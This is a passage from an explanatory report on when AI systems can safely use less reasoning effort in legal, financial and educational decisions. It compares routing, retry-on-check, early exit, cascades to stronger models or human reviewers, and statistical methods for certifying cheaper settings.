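The second rule is much easier to defend. *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* (Mo, Zhao and Geng, 2026) compared two kinds of early exit on mathematics problems. One repeatedly asks the model for its current answer and stops when the answers agree. The other stops when the model is confident enough in a trial answer. With both saving 28% of tokens, the best agreement rule lost 6.0 points of accuracy and the confidence rule lost 0.5, a difference an operator would miss by looking only at the bill.

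Measuring accuracy alone may not be enough. Nguyen, Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models*, found that shortened reasoning sometimes gave weaker support for answers that were still correct. Weaker support could matter in a legal memo even if the conclusion is right. *Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?* (2026) recommends retesting a model's safety and how often it invents facts once its reasoning has been compressed, even when accuracy seems unchanged.

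However, the second rule would still allow a lender to measure the extra wrongful refusals precisely, decide that they cost it little, and go ahead. To protect applicants, the rule must also require the operator to count their losses when deciding whether the measured loss is acceptable.

### More reasoning can make answers worse

A higher reasoning setting doesn't always help, and it can introduce new failures. In Chen and Wang's trading study, switching GPT-5.6 Luna from no reasoning to low reasoning raised the number of unusable responses to price data from 4 to 14 out of 964. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) reports cases in mathematics and science where longer reasoning led open models to abandon right answers.

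This refutes the rule of always using maximum effort, but it doesn't show that less reasoning is safe. In tests by Mo and colleagues, one agreement rule that saved 32% of tokens stopped 216 times on an answer that the model would later have changed. In 155 of those, stopping blocked a correction, and in only 16 did it keep a right answer that the model would have lost. *Don't Overthink, Don't Underthink* (2026), a study of agents, found problems with both too much and too little reasoning. It concludes that designers should match reasoning to the task instead of trying "to maximize reasoning effort". An operator following the second rule would do the same, after measuring what each setting does on its own cases.

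### Energy use

More compute uses more electricity, and the resulting emissions harm people who have no part in the decision. The price of an answer gives a rough upper limit on its electricity use, assuming that the provider at least covers its electricity bill. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, a $2 answer uses at most 20 kilowatt-hours. On a grid that emits 0.4 kg of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, that would produce 8 kg, which would do $1.60 of damage at $200 a tonne. The true figures are probably far lower, because the price also covers chips, buildings and staff.

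Even at this limit, the full cost of the answer rises only from $2 to $3.60. The extra $1.60 is worth spending if more reasoning has a good chance of preventing a $1,000 loss, but not on millions of routine questions where maximum effort achieves nothing. Cheaper answers may not reduce total energy use. *Beyond the Frontier* (2026), which proposes a more efficient way to search for answers, notes that wider use could increase total compute.

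### Comparison with a tired human

Another objection is that it is unfair to hold AI to a standard that an overworked examiner or loan officer doesn't meet. Suppose a tired examiner misjudges 6% of scripts, a model at low effort 4%, and the same model at high effort 3%. Both settings are more accurate than the examiner, which is a good reason to consider using the model but doesn't help an exam board choose between them. If high effort costs a few cents more per script, being better than a tired examiner doesn't justify the extra errors at low effort.

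The average also leaves out how the errors are distributed. Ten tired examiners will probably make different mistakes, while one model may misread the same unusual but correct method in every script. A model with a lower error rate could therefore treat one group of candidates worse than the examiners did. The board must measure to find this out, so the comparison with humans strengthens the case for the second rule.

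### When the alternative is no help

The most serious objection is that a cheap service may be the only one some clients and pupils can get. Many people deal with debts or evictions without a lawyer, and many pupils have no private tutor. Researchers who work on efficiency often mention wider access as a benefit. *Making Slow Thinking Faster* (2025), for example, aims to make reasoning tools "more accessible and sustainable".

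Suppose a legal charity has $10,000 for compute and far more questions than it can answer. Each question costs 24 cents at low effort or $1.78 at max, as in the earlier Fable 5.2 example. Suppose also that the error rate is 10% at low effort and 9% at max.

| | Low effort | Max effort |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 41,700 | 5,600 |
| Right answers | 37,500 | 5,100 |
| Wrong answers | 4,200 | 500 |

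Low effort gives about 32,400 more right answers and 3,700 more wrong ones. It does more good overall unless one wrong answer does more harm than about nine right answers do good. Low effort is probably the better choice for a question about how to ask a landlord for repairs. But a wrong answer about the deadline to contest an eviction could lead to someone losing their home, and that person might have found help elsewhere if the service had declined to answer.

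The rule of always using maximum effort therefore fails when the budget limits how many people get help. The objection is much weaker when compute doesn't limit the service. If the charity receives only 5,000 questions a year, $10,000 pays for maximum effort on all of them. Banks and exam boards can't use the objection to justify a lower setting, because they will process every application or script at either setting.

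Tutoring raises the same question, with an added concern about inequality. If well-funded schools buy high effort and poorer schools buy low effort, the poorer pupils will probably get more wrong explanations and be less likely to have someone at home who can correct them, though they may still learn more than they would without a tutor. A school with a small budget could use low effort for exercises with teacher-checked answers and save higher effort for new explanations.

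Even the second rule could do harm here if a charity had to turn people away while it built a large set of test questions. The charity could instead start with topics where a wrong answer does little damage, tell users about the limits of the service, and ask a volunteer lawyer to check a sample of answers each week. It could send questions about court deadlines straight to a person until it knows how often the model gets them wrong.

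## How can a system save on easy cases only?

A system can give easy cases little reasoning and hard cases more, but it first has to tell them apart. Models are poor at judging difficulty from the question alone. Retrying after a failed check works better if the check is reliable, but many decisions in law, finance and education have no reliable check. For serious decisions, a fixed rule based on what is at stake is safer than an estimate of difficulty.

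| Method | What decides how much reasoning a case gets | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Routing | The question, before any answer exists | A hard question looks easy |
| Laddering | A check on a low-effort answer | The check accepts a wrong answer |
| Early exit | A provisional answer or the model's internal state | Reasoning stops before a correction |
| Cascade | A cheap model's confidence in its answer | The cheap model is confident and wrong |
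| Abstention | Doubt about the answer, or a fixed rule | The person is overloaded or approves a mistake |

### Choosing the effort level from the question

Routing means choosing a model or effort level before work on the answer begins. Sun and colleagues tested a simple version in which each model predicted the lowest effort level that would be enough for a task. The models' choices were not consistently better than levels assigned at random.

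Commercial routers don't do much better. Wang, White and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided*, tested six of them in 14 configurations on 800 tasks, including coding, mathematics and office work. None beat picking at random between two well-chosen models at the same average cost, and the worst was 10.5 percentage points less accurate. The routers' choices were at most weakly related to task difficulty.

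Part of the problem is that developers usually judge routers by accuracy for a given cost. A stronger model helps most on moderately hard questions, as a simple formula shows:

chance of a right answer = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

Suppose a cheap model has an ability of 0 and a strong one has an ability of 2:

| Question | Difficulty | Cheap model | Strong model | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
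| Easy | −3 | 95% | 99% | 4 points |
| Moderately hard | 1 | 27% | 73% | 46 points |
| Very hard | 5 | 1% | 5% | 4 points |

A router that maximises accuracy for its budget will send very hard questions to the cheap model, because the expensive model rarely does better on them. A law firm should send those questions to a lawyer rather than to either model.

The same measure also favours questions with short answers, which cost less to send to the strong model. In one test by Wang, White and colleagues, sending the fifth of questions with the shortest answers to the strong model gave accuracy only 1.6 points lower than sending the hardest fifth, at 1.5% of the cost. A router tuned on this measure could send a quick factual question to the strong model and a long contract analysis to the cheap one.

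The researchers, from the AI company Fastino Labs, built a router without these faults, but it was no more accurate than random choice. Its cheap model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, was only 1.6 points behind Claude Opus 5 and cost 96% less, so routing could add little. Ten times as much training data didn't help the router judge difficulty within unfamiliar sets of questions, which suggests that a question's wording only partly reveals how hard it is. For example, a tenant who asks "Can my landlord do this?" gives no hint that the lease contains an unusual clause.

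Training a model to choose its own reasoning mode may work better, at least in mathematics. *Learning When to Think* (2026) describes a model that learned to choose between no, short and long reasoning. On a standard set of mathematics problems, it used long reasoning more often on problems officially rated as harder, although it had no access to the ratings. It is unclear whether this would carry over to legal or financial questions.

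Even a perfect estimate of a question's difficulty would not show how much harm a wrong answer could do. According to *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026), operators often use a fixed rule that overrides the router and sends legal, financial and medical questions to a stronger model. The paper calls this rule "a policy decision about acceptable failure cost", not an estimate of difficulty.

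### Retrying after a failed check

Laddering starts at low effort and retries at higher effort only if the answer fails a check. Sun and colleagues started each model at its lowest reasoning level and retried once at the highest level tested. They calculated the results from runs they had already recorded, using the benchmarks' own grading as the check.

For all eight models on all four benchmarks, laddering succeeded at least as often as using the highest level for every task. A perfect check guarantees this, because the system keeps every success from the low level and adds those from the high one. Counting both attempts, the median saving across models was 25.3% on AIME, 41.5% on GPQA and 15.5% on the corrected SWE-Bench Pro.

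On the command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench, laddering made four models cheaper and four more expensive. Kimi K3's success rate rose from 73.0% to 84.3% while its bill fell by 30.5%, but DeepSeek V4 Flash's bill rose by 88.3%. Laddering costs less than using high effort throughout if:

cost at low effort ÷ cost at high effort < share of first answers that the check accepts

The very hard question costs $0.24 at low effort on Claude Fable 5.2 and $1.78 at max, a ratio of about 13%. Laddering would therefore save money even if the check rejected 80% of first answers. The margin is smaller for agents, because a failed low-effort attempt can involve many steps and cost almost as much as a high-effort one.

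Some of the improvement comes simply from having a second try. Sun and colleagues compared three ways to use two attempts on the long software tasks of DeepSWE:

| Model | Low, then low | Low, then high | High, then high |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 34.7%, $0.61 | 64.6%, $1.69 | 72.0%, $2.38 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.6%, $1.69 | 76.8%, $3.80 | 79.9%, $6.04 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43.8%, $3.81 | 59.0%, $10.99 | 64.2%, $17.61 |

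Two high-effort (xhigh) attempts succeeded most often. For Sol, they cost $2.25 more per task than laddering and prevented 3.1 more failures per hundred tasks. By the break-even rule, they are worth it if a failure costs more than about $73. Laddering is a good way to save money, but not the most reliable way to use a second attempt.

All these results depend on a perfect check. Suppose low effort gets 800 of 1,000 questions right, and high effort gets the same 800 plus 100 more. With a perfect check, laddering also gets 900 right. If the check wrongly accepts 80 of the 200 wrong answers, only 120 get a second try, and high effort corrects about 60 of them. Laddering then leaves 140 wrong answers, compared with 100 if every question gets high effort.

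The second attempt should usually start from scratch instead of revising the first answer. Du, Guo and colleagues gave models deliberately edited drafts to review (*Cognitive Decision Routing in Large Language Models*, 2025). In one test, Qwen3-14B could solve the questions from scratch, but it lost 61 of 63 correct answers when it rechecked drafts against the source. It lost only seven when given a general instruction to check the calculation. In a similar test, the larger Gemma 4 31B kept all 72 correct answers when it had enough room to review. Reviewing a draft can work, but an operator should test it before relying on it.

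### Which tasks have a trustworthy check?

Software tests can often show whether a program works. In law, finance and education, software can usually check only part of an answer.

| Task | What software can check | What it can't |
|---|---|---|
| Legal citations | Whether the case exists and the quotation matches | Whether the case supports the point |
| Dates and amounts from a document | Whether each one appears in the source | Whether the model missed one |
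| Company filings | Whether totals add up and figures match the cited page | Whether the figure answers the question |
| Credit decisions | Whether the file is complete and within policy limits | Whether the applicant would repay |
| Multiple-choice or numerical exam answers | Whether the answer matches the key | Whether the key is right |
| Essays | Length and format | Quality |

Only exam answers with a fixed key can be checked almost as reliably as the answers in Sun and colleagues' experiment, where the check was perfect, and marking them takes little reasoning anyway. A lender may wait years to learn whether a borrower repaid, and it never learns whether a refused applicant would have.

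A check is useful even if it covers only part of the answer. A law firm can retry whenever a cited case doesn't exist, which catches one kind of error with almost no extra compute. Because the check misses other kinds, the firm should set the minimum effort level by how much harm an error could do, and use the check only to raise effort above that minimum.

### Stopping when the answer looks final

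Early exit works during a single attempt. As Nguyen and colleagues describe it, the system pauses at certain points in the reasoning and estimates whether the model has done enough. If so, it inserts a marker that ends the reasoning and asks for the answer. The estimate can use several signals:

- **Confidence:** The model assigns a high probability to its trial answer.
- **Entropy:** This measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. Two equally likely options have an entropy of 1 bit, while a 99% to 1% split has about 0.08 bits. Low entropy suggests that the model has settled.
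- **Agreement:** Several provisional answers in a row match.
- **Internal activations:** A small trained program, called a probe, reads the numbers inside the model as it works and predicts whether stopping now would give a right answer.

These signals carry some information. In the examples shown in *Early Stopping for Large Reasoning Models via Confidence Dynamics* (2026), models that answered correctly reached high, steady confidence early, while those that answered incorrectly reasoned for longer and their confidence kept fluctuating.

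Agreement between a model's successive answers is a much weaker sign of correctness than it seems. Mo and colleagues tested 3,520 stopping rules based on agreement, and none met their standards for both accuracy and savings. In one example, a model gave the same wrong answer, 37, ten times in a row before it reached the correct answer, 46. In 1,500 runs on mathematics problems, the first answer that stayed the same for three checks was right about half the time, but the answer after the full reasoning was right 90.7% of the time.

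Asking for an answer too early seems to force a guess. When the researchers asked the same question in two ways during the first tenth of the reasoning, the model gave different answers 54% of the time. By the last third, this had fallen to 16%. An operator who sees a stable answer early may be seeing the same guess repeated.

Confidence can mislead too. *When Is Thinking Enough?* (2026) compared three versions of DEER, the confidence-based method that did well in Mo and colleagues' tests. DEER normally also requires the model to end its reasoning by itself after a trial answer. The version that dropped this requirement and relied on confidence alone was the least accurate of the three.

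*Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of wrong answer after an early exit. In a premature exit, stopping caused the error because full reasoning would have corrected the answer. In the other kind, the model would have stayed wrong even with full reasoning. Stopping early doesn't reduce accuracy there, but it can still be dangerous if the operator also uses confidence to decide which answers a person reads. A model that applies a repealed law may have high confidence from the start, so it would stop early and nobody would review its answer.

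### LYNX, an early-exit method

Akgül, Kalaycı and colleagues (2025), in *LYNX*, give a clear example of a method based on internal activations. It works like this:

1. The researchers let a model reason through mathematics problems with known answers.
2. Wherever the model writes "hmm", "wait" or "alternatively", they force it to answer and record whether the answer is right.
3. They train a small probe to predict this from the model's activations at that word.
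4. They set a confidence threshold using separate problems. A higher setting makes the system stop less readily.
5. In use, the probe checks each of these words as it appears and ends the reasoning once the threshold is met.

In one example, the model had to add two bolts of blue fabric and half as many bolts of white. Full reasoning took 1,105 tokens, mostly to recheck the answer of 3. LYNX stopped at the word "wait", after 258 tokens, with the same answer.

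These are the results for QwQ-32B with the confidence setting at 95%:

| Test | Accuracy, full reasoning → LYNX | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 95.2% → 93.7% | 26% |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 91.0% → 90.8% | 22% |
| AMC 2023 (harder competition) | 90.0% → 82.5% | 26% |
| AIME 2024 (very hard competition) | 70.0% → 63.3% | 19% |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) | 84.6% → 84.9% | 25% |

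The largest losses were on the two hardest competitions, where an operator would least want them. The drops were only three problems out of 40 and two out of 30, so they could be chance. The 95% setting refers to how rarely the system should stop too soon on problems like those used to set the threshold, not to the share of answers that will be right.

LYNX also needs access to the model's activations, which customers of closed models such as Claude or GPT don't have. A bank could use it on an open model that it runs itself. But Nguyen and colleagues compared ten early-exit methods on five models and eight benchmarks, and none was consistently best. The methods had the most trouble with programming and factual questions. Models sometimes kept reasoning in the answer after a forced stop, which reduces the saving.

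### Cutting off long reasoning or asking for less

A simpler approach is to stop the model at the same number of tokens on every question. *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, October 2026) tested this with seven reasoning models on five sets of multiple-choice questions. Stopping at 1,500 tokens lowered accuracy from 76.9% to 71.7% and cut the cost to 38% of the full run.

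The cut lowered accuracy most on hard questions. On one set with official difficulty ratings, accuracy fell by 1.6 points on easy questions and 15.6 points on hard ones. The model finishes many easy questions before it reaches the limit, so most of the savings from a fixed cut come from shortening the reasoning on questions that need it.

It helped to have a separate decision model, Jev, read the end of the unfinished reasoning and choose the answer. Accuracy was then 75.8%, at 35% of the full cost. This works only when the system can list the possible answers in advance and has access to the reasoning text.

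The researchers also compared this approach with running GPT-6 Luna at its own low effort setting. Luna was cheaper in all 28 comparisons and at least as accurate in 18. The table shows some results on GPQA Diamond, the graduate-level science questions.

| Setting | Accuracy | Cost per 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Luna, no reasoning | 64.9% | $0.09 |
| Luna, low | 85.1% | $0.31 |
| Luna, medium | 88.1% | $0.63 |
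| Luna, high | 88.1% | $1.03 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash cut at 1,500 tokens, Jev answers | 85.1% | $0.74 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro cut at 1,500 tokens, Jev answers | 84.5% | $4.27 |

Luna was not among the seven models that the researchers cut off, so this doesn't prove that low effort works better than cutting off any one model. But an operator choosing a system can make the same comparison, and a low effort setting is much easier to use. It seems sensible to try that first and keep a hard limit only as protection against runaway costs. *Don't Overthink It* (Yue, Du and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to make such a limit safer by reserving part of the token budget for the answer.

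### Passing doubtful cases to a stronger model

Unlike laddering, a cascade needs no outside check, because the cheap model itself decides which cases to pass on.

Savings vary greatly by task. Wang, Xue and colleagues also had Jev answer directly when it was confident and otherwise called a reasoning model with a token limit. Jev handled 79% to 93% of the questions in two of the sets, but only about 21% in the hardest medical set. On average, this approach saved 77% of the full cost and lowered accuracy by 1.2 points.

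Results on marking differ just as much. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), a cascade matched the best text-writing model on student chemistry answers at 5.6% of its cost. On essays by English learners, the best cascade sent the stronger model 98.5% of the comparisons, so it saved almost nothing. An exam board can't assume a cascade that works in one subject will work in another.

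Wrong answers that the cheap model passes never reach the stronger one. *Jev-LiteMAS* (2026) analyses this for a cheap screen that decides which drafts need a full review:

share sent for review = share faulty × detection rate + share acceptable × false alarm rate

Suppose 10% of 1,000 drafts are faulty, and the screen catches 80% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the good ones. It sends 80 + 45 = 125 drafts for review. The other 20 faulty drafts go out without review, so even a perfect reviewer can't correct them.

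### When the reviewer is a person

The last step in a cascade can be a person. *Cascaded Language Models for Cost-effective Human-AI Decision-Making* (2025) proposes a cheap model, then a larger one, then a human expert if the system is still too uncertain. The earlier rule for when a model should decline assumed that the person always gets the answer right. If the reviewer catches only a share *r* of the errors, review is worthwhile when:

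chance of error > cost of review ÷ (*r* × cost of a missed error)

For the law firm with a $30 review and a $200 error, a reviewer who catches only half the errors raises the chance of error at which review is worth its cost from 15% to 30%. In *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026), which tests this approach on content moderation, a review costs about 64% as much as a missed error. Even a perfect review would be worth its cost only for answers with more than about a 64% chance of being wrong. A law firm shouldn't copy that threshold, because its errors cost far more relative to review.

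A lower effort setting can also increase the reviewers' workload. In the example above, 125 reviews at 20 minutes each take about 42 hours a week. If a cheaper setting doubles the number of faulty drafts to 200, the screen flags 200 drafts instead of 125, and reviewing them takes 67 hours. At the mean US wage, the extra 25 hours cost about $840, so the setting must save at least 84 cents per draft to cover them. The number of faulty drafts that no reviewer sees also doubles, from 20 to 40.

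Overloaded reviewers are more likely to approve whatever the machine proposes, a tendency called automation bias. It can happen even without a heavy workload, as it did with the Greek teachers who corrected harsh marks less when they thought an AI had set them. An organisation can reduce the risk by having reviewers read the question and the sources before they see the model's answer. It can also slip in drafts with known errors to measure how many the reviewers catch. Both take time, so a reviewer's daily quota has to allow for them.

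### A design for a legal-aid service

A charity might use an AI model to answer 1,000 questions a week about housing and debt. It can't reliably judge a question's difficulty from a short message, so it sets the model's minimum reasoning effort by how much a mistake could harm the client.

| Worst likely result of a mistake | Examples | Minimum effort | Who sends the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost time | Which office to contact, how to ask for repairs | Low | The system, after checks |
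| Lost money | What a debt letter means, which benefits to look into | High | The system, after checks and a second model's agreement |
| A lost home or legal right | Eviction, court deadlines, settlement offers | High, to prepare a summary | A lawyer |

The service handles each question in this order:

1. **Ask about danger signs.** A short form asks whether the client has received court papers, faces a deadline or has been asked to sign something. Any "yes" sends the case to a lawyer. Clients may not recognise a court paper, so the system also searches their message and documents for court names and dates.
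2. **Set the minimum effort.** The model can raise the level but never lower it. If the topic is unclear, the service uses the higher level.
3. **Check the sources.** Software confirms that every cited law and case exists, that the law was in force on the relevant date, and that quotations match. It also looks for every date and amount in the client's own documents. No answer skips this step, whatever its effort level.
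4. **Escalate doubtful answers.** The triggers are a failed source check, a missing fact, no suitable authority, or disagreement between the two models. A low-effort answer gets one fresh attempt at high effort. If that also fails, or if the first answer already used high effort, a person takes over.
5. **Review a random sample.** Each week a lawyer reads some of the answers that passed every check, because those are where unnoticed errors would be.

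Some cases always go to a lawyer, regardless of the model's confidence: those with a court date, a threat of eviction or an offer to settle, and those where the client may be in danger or unable to follow written advice. The model can organise the documents, but the lawyer reads the originals before the summary.

Suppose 600 questions start at low effort, 250 at high effort, and 150 go to a lawyer with a high-effort summary. Suppose also that 90 of the low-effort answers need a retry. At the earlier Fable 5.2 prices of $0.24 and $1.78 per question, using max as the high setting, the week costs about $1,016 in compute. Running all 1,000 at max would cost $1,780. (Those prices come from very hard academic questions, so the real figures would probably be lower.)

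The $764 saved pays for about 23 hours of staff time at the mean US wage, enough for 68 more reviews of 20 minutes each. The charity will need those extra reviews, because if 80 answers fail their checks and join the 150 cases that always go to a lawyer, reviewing them all will take about 77 hours a week, enough work for roughly two full-time staff.

When the review queue is full, the service shouldn't release unreviewed answers. It should tell clients how long they will wait and where else they can get help, and put those with the nearest court dates first.

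## What evidence is needed before a cheaper setting is trusted?

Before trusting a cheaper setting, an operator should run both it and full reasoning on the same cases from its own work, then count the losses, meaning the cases that only full reasoning gets right. If there are no losses in 59 cases, the operator can rule out a loss rate above 5% with 95% confidence. A law firm or exam board may need to rule out much lower rates, which can take thousands of cases. The result applies only to the model, settings and kinds of case tested, so a provider's update can make it out of date.

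### Counting the correct answers lost

Lost-correct risk is the share of all questions that full reasoning answers correctly and the cheaper setting does not. Dong and colleagues use it to test early exit and illustrate it with a school mathematics problem. The ages of Darrell and Allen are in the ratio 7 to 11 and add up to 162. How old will Allen be in ten years? The answer is 109. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B reasoned for 1,060 tokens, and the researchers also recorded the answer it would have given at earlier points:

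| Reasoning tokens | 0 | 128 | 256 | 384 | 512 | 768 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | 99 | 99 | 112 | 119 | 109 | 109 | 109 |

Stopping at 512 tokens would have given the right answer with about half the compute. Stopping at 256 would have given 112, and the question would have counted as lost. The earliest answer, 99, is Allen's age today, which is wrong but plausible, like a legal answer that is correct for a slightly different question.

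Average accuracy can hide losses because the cheaper setting also gets some questions right that full reasoning gets wrong:

fall in accuracy = share of questions lost − share gained

Dong and colleagues compared AdaptThink-7B, a model trained to skip reasoning on easy questions, with the model it was built from. On the multiple-choice questions of MMLU-Pro, accuracy fell from 57.7% to 56.7%. But on 9.5% of the questions, AdaptThink was wrong where the original model had been right, and on about 8.5% the reverse was true. On school mathematics, accuracy rose from 89.0% to 90.4%, even though AdaptThink was newly wrong on 4.5% of the questions. A lender that compared only overall accuracy would miss these new errors.

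Lost-correct risk counts only the questions that full reasoning gets right and the cheaper setting gets wrong, so it leaves out the errors that both settings make. *Anytime Safe PAC Efficient Reasoning* (2026) splits the total error into the full model's own error and the loss that the saving adds. If full reasoning gets 10% of questions wrong and the cheaper setting loses correct answers on at most another 5%, up to 15% of the answers could be wrong. In the tests by Dong and colleagues, Qwen3-8B with full reasoning got only about 62% of the science questions in GPQA Diamond right, so a cheaper setting could meet a 5% target there and still get about four in ten questions wrong.

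### Choosing a setting with Learn-then-Test

Suppose an operator tries 20 settings that all lose too many answers, and each has a 5% chance of looking safe by luck. If the results are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one looks safe, and the operator would probably choose it. Learn-then-Test, a general statistical method that Dong and colleagues apply to early exit, prevents this. It works as follows:

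1. The operator chooses a risk target, such as losing at most 5% of questions, and a confidence level, such as 95%.
2. It collects a calibration set, which is a set of questions with known answers that it has not used to design or tune the settings.
3. It lists the candidate settings from the most cautious to the cheapest, before looking at any results.
4. It starts with the most cautious candidate and counts how many correct answers that candidate loses.
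5. It calculates how likely so few losses would be if the true risk were 5%. If the chance is 5% or less, the candidate passes.
6. It moves on to the next candidate and stops at the first one that fails.
7. It deploys the cheapest candidate that passed, or keeps full reasoning if none did.

Here is an invented example with a calibration set of 500 questions. The candidates are limits on the number of reasoning tokens.

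| Token limit | Correct answers lost | Chance of so few losses at a true risk of 5% | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 4 | under 0.1% | Passes |
| 3,000 | 9 | under 0.1% | Passes |
| 2,000 | 15 | 2% | Passes |
| 1,500 | 21 | 24% | Fails |
| 1,000 | not tested | – | – |

The operator would deploy the 2,000-token limit. The 1,500-token limit fails even though it lost only 4.2% of the questions, because a setting with a true risk of 5% would do at least that well about a quarter of the time. To pass with 500 questions, a candidate can lose at most 16, or 3.2%.

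The operator never tests the 1,000-token limit, so a lucky result can't lead it to choose that limit. This fixed order keeps the chance of approving an unsafe setting at 5%, however many candidates are on the list.

Dong and colleagues tested stopping rules, but the same steps would work for effort settings. An operator could list xhigh, high, medium and low in that order and compare each with max. This needs no access to the model's internals, so customers of closed models could do it.

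### A plain limit or a learned rule?

Dong and colleagues tested four openly downloadable models: Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B and two smaller models trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. They used five benchmarks, which cover mathematics, multiple-choice word problems, science and general academic subjects, and ran 15 of the 20 possible pairings of model and benchmark.

The study compared two ways to save compute. A token budget cuts off the model's reasoning at the same length for every question. A learned rule has the model give a provisional answer at up to 14 points and stops the reasoning when a small classifier predicts that stopping is safe. The classifier combines several signals, including confidence and agreement.

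With a target of losing at most 5%, the plain budget saved 20.5% of tokens on average and the learned rule 22.7%. The averages hide large differences:

| Benchmark and model | Saved by plain budget | Saved by learned rule |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics), Qwen3-32B | 33.6% | 50.6% |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics), Qwen3-8B | 13.7% | 25.2% |
| GPQA Diamond (science), Qwen3-32B | 4.7% | 19.2% |
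| MMLU-Pro (academic subjects), Qwen3-32B | 33.4% | 19.2% |
| MMLU-Pro, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 30.2% | 23.9% |

The plain budget saved more than the learned rule in eight of the 15 combinations, including all four on MMLU-Pro, although some of the differences were too small to be sure of. On the two free-form mathematics benchmarks, the learned rule saved 10.4 to 17.0 percentage points more with the Qwen3 models, but its accuracy was 2.4 to 2.9 points lower than with full reasoning.

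The plain budget did well on MMLU-Pro partly because full reasoning got 18% to 41% of the questions wrong. Stopping early on those questions saves tokens and can't lose a correct answer. The learned rule benefits from the same effect, because its training labels stopping as safe whenever full reasoning would also have been wrong. But a law firm should send the questions that full reasoning gets wrong to a lawyer.

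The better choice also depended on the permitted loss and the prices. In eight combinations, the option that saved more changed at least once as the permitted loss rose from 5% to 20%. The learned rule also saves less if the provider charges for rereading the reasoning at every check. When reread text cost a quarter as much per token as new output, the learned rule with 14 checks saved nothing with Qwen3-32B on GSM8K or MMLU-Pro, while the plain budget still saved about a quarter.

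The slowest answers also matter for services with deadlines. On MMLU-Pro with Qwen3-8B, nine in ten answers arrived within 139 seconds with full reasoning, within 63 seconds with the learned rule and within 48 seconds with the plain budget.

Dong and colleagues recommend trying a plain budget first, because it needs no training data. An operator with enough labelled questions can run both options through the same test and deploy whichever passing option uses less compute. This saved 23.7% on average, slightly more than always using either one.

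These results come from questions with short answers that software can grade. A provisional answer had at most 48 tokens, which is enough for a number but not for legal advice. The percentages are therefore weak evidence of how much a law firm could save, but the firm can use the same procedure if experts mark the answers.

### Giving up early and skipping reasoning

*Conformal Thinking* (Wang, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) uses two stopping thresholds. The upper one stops the model when it is confident enough in its answer. The lower one rises as the reasoning gets longer and stops the model if its confidence isn't growing fast enough. Without the lower threshold, the model might use up the whole token budget on a question it can't solve.

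The upper threshold can stop reasoning on a confident wrong answer, and the lower one can stop it on a question that the model would have solved. The operator sets a limit on each error. The limit on confident wrong answers includes those that full reasoning would also have got wrong, which lost-correct risk leaves out. In law or finance, reaching the lower threshold could also trigger a handover to a person.

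Wang, Suresh and colleagues also show why an operator shouldn't just choose the threshold that uses the least compute while meeting the error target on its test questions. They set thresholds for Qwen3-8B on 50 competition problems, measured the errors on other problems, and repeated this with 40 random splits. Without a correction for the small sample, errors exceeded the target in many runs. Adding a safety margin based on the sample size kept errors below the target.

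*PAC Reasoning* (2025) applies a similar test to whether a model should reason at all. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", meaning that the loss stays within a chosen tolerance with a chosen probability. A non-reasoning version of the model answers every question first. If its uncertainty score is above a threshold, the reasoning version answers instead.

On competition mathematics, with losses limited to 3%, the PAC method lost 2.1% of the questions on average and saved 37.6% of tokens. It used the reasoning version for about one question in five. A learned router saved 74.7% but lost 4.4%, so an operator that compared only savings would have chosen the router, which broke the limit. The PAC method's savings had a standard deviation of 23 percentage points between repeats, so an operator can't rely on the average when budgeting.

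| Method | What it decides | Which errors it limits |
|---|---|---|
| Early exit with Learn-then-Test (Dong and colleagues) | When to stop reasoning | Correct answers lost by stopping |
| *Conformal Thinking* | When to stop or give up | Confident wrong answers, and giving up too soon |
| *PAC Reasoning* | Whether to reason at all | Losses compared with the reasoning version |

All three limits are averages over many questions. None of them gives the chance that a particular client's answer is wrong.

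### When the cases change

The guarantees apply only if future questions come from the same mix as the calibration questions. A change in this mix is called distribution shift. It would happen to a lender if a recession brought in more applicants with irregular income, and to an exam board if it introduced a new syllabus.

Dong and colleagues tested this on 44 pairings of benchmarks, choosing a setting on one benchmark and using it unchanged on the other. The plain budget and the learned rule each lost more than the permitted 5% in 18 pairings. In their worst pairings, they lost 50.8% and 45.0% of the questions, respectively.

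The direction of the move mattered most. Settings chosen on questions that needed little reasoning cut too much of it on questions that needed more. When the researchers moved the plain budget for Qwen3-8B from school mathematics to competition mathematics, the model lost 22.6% of the questions. Moves in the other direction rarely broke the target but gave up much of the possible saving. The plain budget saved 6.7% on average, when one chosen for the new questions would have saved 24.3%.

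Repeating the test on questions from the new benchmark brought the average loss back below 5% in all 44 pairings. The test needed at least 59 questions for a cheaper setting to pass, or 72 when the operator chose between the two kinds of rule, so none could pass with 25 or 50.

Smaller shifts may do less damage. *PAC Reasoning* found that a threshold set on competition problems stayed within its limit on average when 10% to 30% of the test questions came from a harder competition, although the system used the reasoning version more often and saved less. Wang, Suresh and colleagues also found that their corrected thresholds held between mathematics and science questions, but the lower threshold held less well when moving from short to long reasoning. Benchmarks differ from one another more than one month's loan applications differ from the next, so 18 failures in 44 probably overstates the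 risk from ordinary drift. That failure rate is a fair warning for a law firm that tests a setting on tenancy questions and then uses it for commercial leases.

### What a 5% loss means in practice

The 5% target suits a research paper but would be far too high for many decisions in law, finance and education. For an exam board issuing 10,000 pass-or-fail results, it would allow up to 500 wrong results that full reasoning would have got right. If the board marks each candidate's 20 answers separately, the target would allow an average of up to one such error per candidate.

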